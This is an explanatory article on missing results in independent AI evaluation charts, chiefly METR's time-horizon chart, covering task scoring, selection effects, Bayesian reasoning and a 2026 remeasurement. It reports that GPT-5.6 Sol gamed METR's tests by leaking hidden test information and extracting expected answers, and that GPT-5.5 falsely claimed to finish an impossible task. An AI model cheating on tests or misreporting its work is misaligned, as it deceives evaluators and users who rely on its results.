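# Gaps in Independent Testing of AI Models and How to Read the Charts They Leave

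## What an evaluator's chart records and why points go missing

Independent evaluators are organisations that test AI models they did not develop and publish the results. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one index. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare the models' answers, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before their release. Journalists, investors and governments use charts of such results to judge how fast AI is advancing. No evaluator tests everything. An evaluator's coverage, meaning the share of relevant releases for which it has published a result, is usually well below 100%.

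A gap on one of these charts is easy to misread. A reader who opened METR's chart on 10 February 2026 would have found a result for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December, but none for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five days earlier. The reader might have concluded that the new model was worse than the old one. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That day a blog, akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), recorded the new model's time horizon as 14.5 hours, compared with 6.6 hours for the previous best.

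This reader has confused three claims: that METR has published no result, that the new model scored low, and that it is less capable than its predecessor, which would be a regression. The first is about what METR has published. The second requires a score and something to compare it with. The third is about the model itself, and supporting it requires comparable results for both models, with a large enough difference to be meaningful. A model can score low without having regressed if its predecessor scored even lower. A regression can also go unnoticed if nobody tests the model.

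Even a published score is uncertain. The blog entry that reported the record for Opus 4.6 labelled GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, a "REGRESSION" because its 6.5 hours was 1% below the figure for GPT-5.2. Two weeks later METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, although the model had not changed.

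### What goes into a point

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's chart as a scatter plot in which each point pairs a release date with an estimated score. METR has to settle many questions before it can plot a point.

Each point on the chart needs a particular version of the model. One name can cover several snapshots, saved versions that may differ from the one the public gets, so METR's log lists an entry from May 2026 as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". The version named on the chart is sometimes not the one tested. When Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the chart in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested the closest models still on sale, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the older models' release dates.

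The model also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step through a task. METR chooses one after trial runs on a small development set, so a score reflects both the model and the scaffold. GPT-2, from 2019, could not use the scaffold because it could not take in enough text at once. Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on all the longer tasks because the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on them. Dropping those zeros barely changed their results.

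METR's task set has also changed, and scores from different sets are not strictly comparable. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks and the version that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take around 30 hours. A program scores every task. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

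The release date is the day the developer first announced the model, regardless of when the evaluator tested it. A late result therefore appears among older points, so a part of the chart that looked complete can change months later.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR scores a model by its time horizon, the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the score measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works. When models succeed, they generally finish much faster than people do.

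METR sets each task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it, timing them, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks lacked usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate for those. The model then attempts every task several times (six or eight, depending on the period), and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

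METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $p$ is the predicted chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The fitting procedure finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

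For a model with $h$ at 60 minutes and $\beta$ at 1, the curve predicts an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at around 15 minutes.

The 50% success rate is an average over very different kinds of tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal gains in ability. The curve treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. By their analysis, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute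 one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR estimates the error range by resampling its own data. It draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A main author on the 2025 paper, writing for METR, said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because a task set that happens to be easy raises both estimates. Even so, the same author sees little sense in caring whether a model is just below the best one or 20% above it, so a 1% "regression" is too small to matter.

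The range also does not cover every choice METR had to make. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the small public part of the task set, and the horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can matter, since the model did especially well on a few of the public ones.

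### Doubling time and the line of record-holders

A hypothetical chart shows four models: one released in January with a horizon of 60 minutes, one in April with 40, one in July with 120 and one the following January with 240. The record line joins only the models that beat everything before them, so it runs 60, 120, 240 and skips the April model. The record's doubling time is therefore six months. The April model's result is low compared with the record, but it is a large improvement if its developer's previous model reached only 20 minutes. If the July model were missing from the chart, the record would appear to stand still for a year.

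Real data points are scattered, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend line. They regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release date, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, and divided the logarithm of 2 by the slope to get the doubling time. For 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025, the doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249. For models from 2024 alone, it was 104 days. A doubling time describes the trend across a set of models over a period and does not directly measure any one model.

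Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of their trend more than any single horizon, because an unlucky choice of tasks tends to shift all the models' horizons together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

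A chart designed to measure a slope can do so with a couple of dozen models, provided the choice of models does not skew the slope. It does not have to include every release, but people tend to read it as a complete list. Even Nguyen and Fithian write that METR updated the chart "with each new AI release", while METR warns on its own page that it may skip some entirely.

### Reasons for a missing point

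Across the different evaluators, a model may have no point for any of the following reasons.

- The evaluator has not finished: METR's process typically takes at least one to two weeks, including checks for runs in which the model gamed the scoring.
- The evaluator has limited capacity and spent it on other models.
- The evaluator has no suitable access, either because the developer has not granted it or because, for an open model, no hosting company will run it without keeping a copy of METR's private tasks.
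- The developer withdrew the model before anyone tested it, which is why the original GPT-3 needed a stand-in.
- The evaluator has a score but considers it too uncertain to publish.
- The developer never submitted the model to a leaderboard that relies on submissions.
- The evaluator removed an earlier result, for instance because it found a fault in the test.

Several of these reasons have no obvious connection with how good the model is. An uncertain score can even be a sign of strength. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the 228-task set because the set has too few tasks hard enough to measure such models precisely. But a developer that keeps a model off a leaderboard may have seen a disappointing score in private.

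Statisticians usually sort such gaps by whether the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. This approach goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*.

Results are missing completely at random when every model has the same chance of a gap, regardless of what it would have scored or anything else known about it. An evaluator that could test only half of the year's releases and chose them at random would produce gaps of this kind. Gaps caused by accidents are often close to random, but not always. Kwa and colleagues lost a small number of runs to infrastructure faults, and if longer runs have more time to crash, hard tasks will lose more runs than easy ones.

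Results are missing at random, in Rubin's rather confusing phrase, when the chance of a gap depends only on facts the analyst already has. METR (2026) did not re-estimate any model from before 2023 after moving to the 228 tasks. Release dates are public, and if they alone decided which models METR left out, the scores those models would have got on the new tasks did not affect the choice. An analyst can work with a gap like that. METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models and got the same doubling time as before.

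Results are "missing not at random" when the chance of a gap depends on the missing score even after the analyst has allowed for everything known. Low scores go missing when a developer tests privately and submits only its successes, and high scores go missing when an evaluator holds back any score too high for its tasks to measure. The reader therefore needs to know whether low or high scores are more likely to be missing.

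Let $R$ be the event that a result is published, $Y$ the score and $X$ the known facts. The probability of $R$ is constant if results are missing completely at random. It depends only on $X$ if they are missing at random, and also on $Y$ if they are missing not at random. The plotted points cannot show whether $Y$ matters once $X$ is known, because checking would require the unpublished values of $Y$. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the evaluator's stated policy, the dates of release and testing, or another organisation's results for the same model.

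## Three 2026 models that METR's chart left out

In mid-August 2026, METR listed three "recent models that don't currently have time horizons" on the chart's page: Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Grok 4.3 from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. METR had measured the models that came just before two of them, adding Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart in February and GPT-5.4 in April. The chart's Opus series therefore ended at 4.6, and its GPT-5 series ended at 5.4.

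METR doesn't give a separate reason for leaving out each model, so an outsider can't be certain why any one of them is missing. But METR does describe how it picks and tests models, in enough detail to show that a model's absence from the chart is weak evidence that the model is worse.

### How METR chooses models

METR tries to evaluate notable releases, but it has limited capacity and does not promise to cover them all. It tends to favour evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI. It also sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It asks readers not to treat its reporting as "a complete record of the most capable models".

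METR says it publishes an estimate for every model once the model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind.

A model can therefore be left off the chart at two points, and its capability may matter at both. METR first decides whether to test the model. A model that looks no more capable than existing ones adds little new risk, so an organisation that ranks its work by risk can more easily skip it. That would make weak models somewhat more likely to be missing, although METR does not say it has skipped any particular model for this reason. After testing a model, METR decides whether it trusts the measurement. It does not list a low score among its reasons for holding a result back, and its doubts have tended to concern strong models because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

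METR had other work competing for its time in 2026. For its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, it had ten business days of access to the model and used capability tests built on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. In November METR also published a study of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, as Newsroom America reports, and an update to its own tests in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored those designs themselves, which takes staff time that an automatic scoring program would save, and considered none of them useful.

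This is roughly what one would expect from METR's policy, since people who are assessing whether AI is speeding up a leading developer's research can't run the standard tasks on Grok 4.3 at the same time.

### From access to a published estimate

METR starts an evaluation by connecting to the new model and trying to understand how it behaves. If the model isn't public yet, METR also has to arrange access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI serve the three missing models themselves, so the hosting problem that can delay the evaluation of an open model probably didn't keep them off the chart.

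METR then uses its development set to choose a scaffold. One option is ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, takes an action and reads the result. Others include the coding tools Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. The development tasks are separate from the larger test set, so METR does not tune the scaffold on the test tasks.

This tuning is mainly meant to remove spurious failures, where the model fails because of a fault in the setup. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, but it could have been 161 without failures that looked spurious. An evaluator that rushed this step would publish sooner, but some of its low scores would be wrong.

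The main test consists of six independent runs on every task, each with a limit on time and on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. METR says this comes to around 1,000 runs, which should in theory take about a day. In practice, it often has to restart some of them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, since a model that runs out partway through a task will look weaker than it is. METR also checks for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others by hand, and several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide on any score changes. METR calculates the time horizon only after these checks.

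METR usually takes at least one to two weeks after a model's release to add it to the chart, though it says it is working to shorten the wait. Opus 4.6 took 15 days to appear. Unless METR had access before the release, a model missing from the chart in its first two weeks may be missing only because METR hasn't finished its work.

Most of these steps can only delay a result, but the review for cheating can prevent one. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that followed GPT-5.5. METR ran the final version on the standard task set through the API. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

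METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% range from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. When METR excluded them, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

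All three calculations used the same runs, but their results differ by a factor of more than 20. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It published the figures in its report but left GPT-5.6 Sol off the chart, so someone who looked only at the chart would not have known that METR had tested the model.

METR still believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement was less precise than a time horizon, but it was enough for METR to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

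The chart had no figure for GPT-5.5, which also makes GPT-5.6 Sol harder to interpret. Even if METR had settled on 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers could not have told from the chart whether it was better or worse than GPT-5.5, its immediate predecessor. They could have compared it with GPT-5.4, two versions earlier.

### Whether the three models had got worse

While these three models were missing, METR had mostly stopped adding others too. Its last addition was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, and by mid-August 97 days had passed without another. The longest previous gap in its log was 72 days, in the spring of 2025. In October, Nguyen and Fithian still described the chart as ending with Claude Mythos in May.

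Five months after that last entry, METR had not added Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, but it had not added any other developer's model either. Skipping one model while adding its rivals would raise questions about that model, but a halt to the whole chart needs a general explanation. METR returned to the chart in November, when Kinniment and colleagues published an update whose title describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". By then the newest models included Opus 5.5, which METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations.

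Results from other evaluators are better evidence of a model's abilities than its absence from METR's chart. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it topped leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles and overall intelligence, placing above every earlier OpenAI model on those lists. That makes a general regression unlikely. A reader who took the model's absence from METR's chart as a sign of decline would have been wrong, at least about the abilities those leaderboards measure.

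GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor in one independent test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave it an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's internal monitoring of its coding agents showed a similar pattern. This deterioration matters to anyone who relies on the model's reports of its own work. But the test measures honesty about a task that no model could do, so it is not evidence that GPT-5.5 is less capable. The lying might have given METR's reviewers more to check, though METR has not said so.

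Claude Opus 4.7 can be compared with rivals on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partly right or not at all, among those it did not get fully right. The rate was about 36% for Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 86% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 did best of the three, but the figures don't include Opus 4.6, so they can't show whether Anthropic's model improved. The rate is also a poor measure of overall knowledge, because a model that answers more questions correctly than its rivals can still have a high rate if it guesses at all the rest.

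Grok 4.3 is the hardest of the three to judge from METR's data. The only xAI model in METR's log is Grok 4, which METR added in July 2025. Its horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes was the longest METR had published by then. Even if METR had tested Grok 4.3 on the day of its release, the chart would have shown how far xAI had come since Grok 4, but it could not have shown whether Grok 4.3 was a regression from any stronger version xAI had released in between.

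Checking a second site may not turn up the missing models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR's analysis, so any model without a METR estimate will be missing there too. Its absence from both sites is therefore not evidence that two independent evaluators passed over it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, a late result that was low

Sometimes a model that is slow to appear does score below the leaders. METR was late in testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It estimated a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes for the June 2025 preview version, compared with about 90 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and about 80 for Claude Opus 4.

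They could have based the same guess on better evidence. The model's score of 59.6% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, was never outstanding. A rough conversion from that score gave a horizon of about 50 minutes, which was somewhat too high but much closer to METR's figure than o3's 90 minutes was.

The low score still wasn't a regression. A regression would require an earlier Gemini model with a horizon longer than 39 minutes, and METR's log has no entry for an earlier Gemini. (The log also omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which METR has measured, so it isn't a complete record of METR's measurements.) An earlier Gemini above 39 minutes also seems unlikely. The longest horizon that Kwa and colleagues found in their original study, which ran to early 2025, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, so an older Gemini would have had to be close to the best in the world at these tasks while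 attracting little notice.

The two comparisons can easily give different results, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at 113 minutes, which was second to GPT-5's 137 minutes but about two thirds longer than the 68 minutes of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

A time horizon of 39 minutes also describes performance on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work. A model can trail in one kind of work and lead in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of o3 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and some users who had long preferred Claude had switched to Gemini for analysing text. Even a real fall in time horizon from one Gemini model to the next would therefore have been mainly evidence about software tasks, and weaker evidence about general ability.

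### How far an absence should move a reader

In 2025 a reader who expected a low score from Gemini 2.5 Pro was right, and in 2026 a reader who expected a decline in GPT-5.5 was wrong. Two cases can't establish how often such guesses succeed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, at least makes clear what the answer depends on:

$$P(\text{regression} \mid \text{absent}) = \frac{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{regression})\,P(\text{regression})}{P(\text{absent})}$$

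The left side is the probability that a model has regressed, given that it is missing from the chart. $P(\text{regression})$ is the reader's estimate of that probability before seeing the chart. The term beside it is the probability that a regressed model would be missing. The denominator is the probability that a model would be missing, regressed or not.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of new models are worse than their predecessors, so that out of 1,000 new models, 100 have regressed and 900 have not. Suppose also that the evaluator leaves 60% of the regressed models and 50% of the rest off its chart. The chart would then be missing 60 regressed models and 450 others, so about 12% of the missing models would be regressions. Learning that a model is missing therefore raises the probability that it has regressed only slightly, from 10% to about 12%.

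Other selection rules give quite different answers from the same starting point.

| Chance of absence if the model regressed | Chance of absence if it did not | Regressed models missing, per 1,000 releases | Other models missing, per 1,000 releases | Chance that a missing model regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 450 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40 | 540 | 7% |

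The second row could describe a leaderboard to which developers submit mainly their successes. A model's absence is then a fair reason for suspicion, but three out of four missing models still have not regressed. The third row could describe an evaluator that has trouble measuring the strongest models. In that case, a model's absence lowers the probability that it regressed.

The result depends on the ratio between the first two columns. An evaluator that left out only 6% of regressed models and 5% of the rest would give the same 12% as the first row. Readers therefore can't judge from coverage alone, however low or high, whether the missing models are more likely to have regressed.

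The ratio also changes with time. In the first few days after a release, almost every new model is missing because testing takes the evaluator a week or two. If the chance of absence is 99% for a regressed model and 98% for any other, the probability of regression stays at about 10%. An absence is informative only after the evaluator has had time to publish, and only if it has kept publishing results for similar models in the meantime.

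For METR the ratio is probably not far from one, because its rules have opposing effects. METR prefers tests that bear on risk, so it is more likely to skip a weak model. But that preference depends mostly on how a model compares with everything else available, while regression means doing worse than its own predecessor. A developer in fourth place could double the time horizon of its last model and still be low on METR's list. METR also insists on an estimate it can stand behind, which tends to exclude models that are too strong for the tasks or that cheat so much that their scores mean little.

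The likely reason for a model's absence may differ from model to model. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so a successor only a third better would have reached the 16-hour mark. Its absence is therefore at least as consistent with an improvement as with a decline. For Grok 4.3, the last xAI figure is so old that a reader has little basis for guessing whether METR considered the model a low priority or had trouble measuring it, so it is reasonable to leave the initial probability unchanged.

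GPT-5.5 is different because there is direct evidence about its performance, since it topped several major leaderboards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regressed model has a 5% chance of doing that and any other new model from a leading developer has a 50% chance. The leaderboard results then divide the odds of regression by ten, which lowers the suspicious 25% in the table to about 3%. This assumes that, among regressed models and among the rest, leaderboard results are unrelated to whether a model is missing from METR's chart. One decent comparison with the predecessor therefore outweighs a gap on the chart, even under the selection rule that makes the gap look worst.

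## METR's January 2026 remeasurement of 14 of 33 models

In January 2026 METR replaced its first task suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. It rescored only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, leaving 19 without scores on the new suite. On the new scores, time horizons since 2023 doubled every 131 days, compared with every 165 days on the old ones. The shorter list of models explains very little of this change, which readers can check using the data METR published.

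### New tasks and new software

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The additions all came from HCAST, its collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Most of the tasks it removed or revised were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and had estimated the times for the rest.

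*How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the blogger shash42, criticized the old suite, TH1, for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the time horizons of the best 2025 models. Solving one or two more of those tasks could raise a model's horizon significantly. The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% range fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

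METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A score could therefore change because of the tasks, the software or chance. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to chance, but the causes are hard to separate for some models. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and software. Changing either one alone lowered it to 6 minutes, and changing both lowered it to 5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stayed between 56 and 60 minutes throughout.

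### The models METR did not measure again

METR gives three reasons for the shorter list, and they affect the remaining set in different ways.

Some models were no longer publicly available. Developers usually withdraw a model after replacing it, so this mainly excludes old models, whether or not they were good when released. METR had run the new tasks on o1-preview and a version of the original GPT-4, using the old software, before OpenAI withdrew them. Without that GPT-4 result, the new trend would lack its earliest point.

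Remeasuring GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to the scaffold. They have the lowest scores on the chart, but because they are also the oldest models, leaving them out does not bias the trend for later years. Without them, though, TH1.1 alone can't show how fast models improved before GPT-4.

METR skipped other models because they had been far from the frontier when they came out and were unlikely to change the trend. This selects models by score, so most of those left look like an advance. METR counts 17 of the 33 models with old scores as state of the art, compared with 11 of the 14 with new scores. Dropping weak models barely affects the trend line, because it follows the frontier. But the smaller set overstates how often new models beat old ones, since it leaves out many that didn't.

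METR had already published a TH1 score for every model it skipped, which is unusual when models are selected by score. If those scores and the release dates explain its choices, the skipped models' new scores are missing at random in Rubin's sense.

The three reasons may not cover every model, and METR introduces them with the word "including". Its comparison of old and new scores has no new figure for Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All five were 2025 models with old horizons between 75 and 173 minutes, so none had been far from the frontier. Grok 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had each beaten every earlier model on the old tasks. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the new chart on 3 February, according to its update log, which suggests that it had not yet finished with that model.

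### How the scores moved

METR's comparison includes seven models with both scores. The horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Released | Old horizon (TH1) | New horizon (TH1.1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
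| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The remeasurement lowered the estimates for the early models and raised those for the later ones, which makes the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so implied growth rose from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

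METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that TH1.1 therefore measures a slightly different trend. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), instead treated the update as confirmation that progress had sped up in 2024, though it acknowledged that METR's choice of tasks could explain the apparent speedup.

### Separating changed scores from changed membership

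The simplest check compares the same two models on both suites. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after the original GPT-4. The doubling time between them is the number of days divided by the number of doublings:

$$\frac{986}{\log_2(289/5.4)} \approx 172 \text{ days (old)}, \qquad \frac{986}{\log_2(320/3.5)} \approx 151 \text{ days (new)}$$

The set of models is unchanged here, so the new scores alone shorten the doubling time by 21 days. About four fifths of that comes from GPT-4's lower score and the rest from Opus 4.5's higher score.

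A check based on two points can't show much more than this. It leaves out the models in between, including GPT-5 and the November version of GPT-4, whose scores moved most. It is also very sensitive to errors at either end. The new 95% range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes. The low end would give a doubling time of 176 days, and the high end 128 days. The check also doesn't explain why METR's own figure fell further, to 131 days. The remaining 20 days could look like an effect of the missing models.

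A trend line through all seven models in the table is a better test, and it gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old scores and 138 days with the new ones. GPT-4o can be added as an eighth model, using the 9.2 and 5 minutes from METR's software comparison.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old scores | Doubling time, new scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 only | 172 days | 151 days |
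| The seven models in METR's comparison | 174 days | 138 days |
| The same seven and GPT-4o | 166 days | 131 days |
| METR's published trends since 2023, with different models in each | 165 days | 131 days |

The new scores for a fixed set of eight models show almost exactly the change that METR reported, so changes in which models were included can explain very little of it.

Membership can also be tested directly, by keeping the old scores and removing models. The revised version of METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, includes old horizons for several 2024 models. Together with METR's comparison, it supplies old scores for 13 models since 2023 that set a record when they came out. A line through them gives a doubling time of 166 days. Taking out Grok 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the three that METR had not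 remeasured, shortens it by less than two days. (The calculation omits o1-preview, which neither table lists. It came out near the middle of the period, where one model has little effect on the slope.)

The January revision mostly widened the gap between the GPT-4 generation and the models of 2025. Among the five models from 2025, the new scores shorten the doubling time only from 122 days to 118. Five models in nine months make a weak trend, but the change over the longer period is much larger. The revision is therefore poor evidence that progress during 2025 was faster than METR had thought. These fits can't show which suite is more accurate.

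Time horizons are also least informative for the GPT-4 generation, because its horizons fall in a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A small change in a model's success rate can therefore change its horizon a lot. When Nguyen and Fithian accounted for this, the six horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed substantially, some to values outside METR's 95% ranges.

How the two versions of GPT-4 compare depends on the tasks and the curve used. The November version's horizon was 57% longer than the original's on the old suite, but only 3% longer on the new one. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) refitted METR's newer data with an isotonic curve, which can take any shape as long as success never rises with task length. This reversed the order, with horizons of 3.1 minutes for the original and 2.0 minutes for the November version.

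The January doubling times are probably also a little too short. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 made every success curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which makes the trend between them steeper.

### The trend from 2019 to 2025

The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but that figure combines the new scores with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reusing the old scores is reasonable for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their scores came from 66 very short tasks, none longer than 30 seconds, and TH1.1 has the same number of these. The added tasks all take at least about a minute, and GPT-3 had failed every task of that kind in the old suite, so more of them would hardly have changed its horizon. Reuse is less clearly reasonable for GPT-3.5, which solved 95% of the very short tasks and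 1% of the HCAST ones. Its horizon depends partly on how hard the easiest HCAST tasks are, and METR had changed the HCAST collection.

The unchanged figure is less reassuring than it looks. Scores rose by about 13 doublings from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5's roughly five hours, and the new score for Opus 4.5 adds only about 0.15 of a doubling. A line fitted over that range can stay where it is even if the later data rise much more steeply. METR found that the combined data fit a straight line slightly less well than the old data did. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) also combined the two suites to cover every model METR had measured. Its main analysis, which used the TH1.1 data, found that four shapes of growth fitted equally well, some of them faster than exponential, although their forecasts differed by years.

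*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for a change in the pace of AI progress using an index built from many benchmarks. Its best estimate was that growth became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just short of the paper's twofold threshold. This makes it less likely that the faster pace since 2024 comes only from METR's choice of tasks and models, but it doesn't show whether 131 days is a better figure than 165.

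### Does choosing frontier models make growth look steady?

A more general objection is that METR's choice of models builds steady growth into its chart. Shash42 argues that METR adds only models it thinks are likely to push the frontier, and that developers are trying to improve at the kinds of task it uses. Given those choices and METR's logistic curve, a steady exponential trend would appear "almost tautologically".

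METR's trend is meant to follow record-holding models. Kwa and colleagues set out to measure how the time horizons of frontier models grow, which is the relevant trend for anyone worried about what the most capable systems can do. This explains why METR would choose such models, but the choice could still affect how steady the growth looks.

A line of record-holders can't go down, so its upward direction is built in, but how fast it rises depends on how fast models improve. If no model improved for a year, the next record would arrive a year later and the line would be flatter. One commenter on the post made essentially this point, and Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. Shash42 guessed in the discussion that models would have had to make no progress for months to break the trend.

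The logistic curve does not seem to be responsible for the exponential growth either. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replaced it with a straight line and still got exponential growth. The employee explained that the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, and that models' overall success rates have risen at a steady pace. Another commenter pointed out how much the scale matters. Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 75% of the tasks and o3 on about 66%, a difference that METR's method turns into roughly a threefold gap in time horizon. This is a good reason to interpret a doubling carefully, but it would apply equally if METR tested every model ever released.

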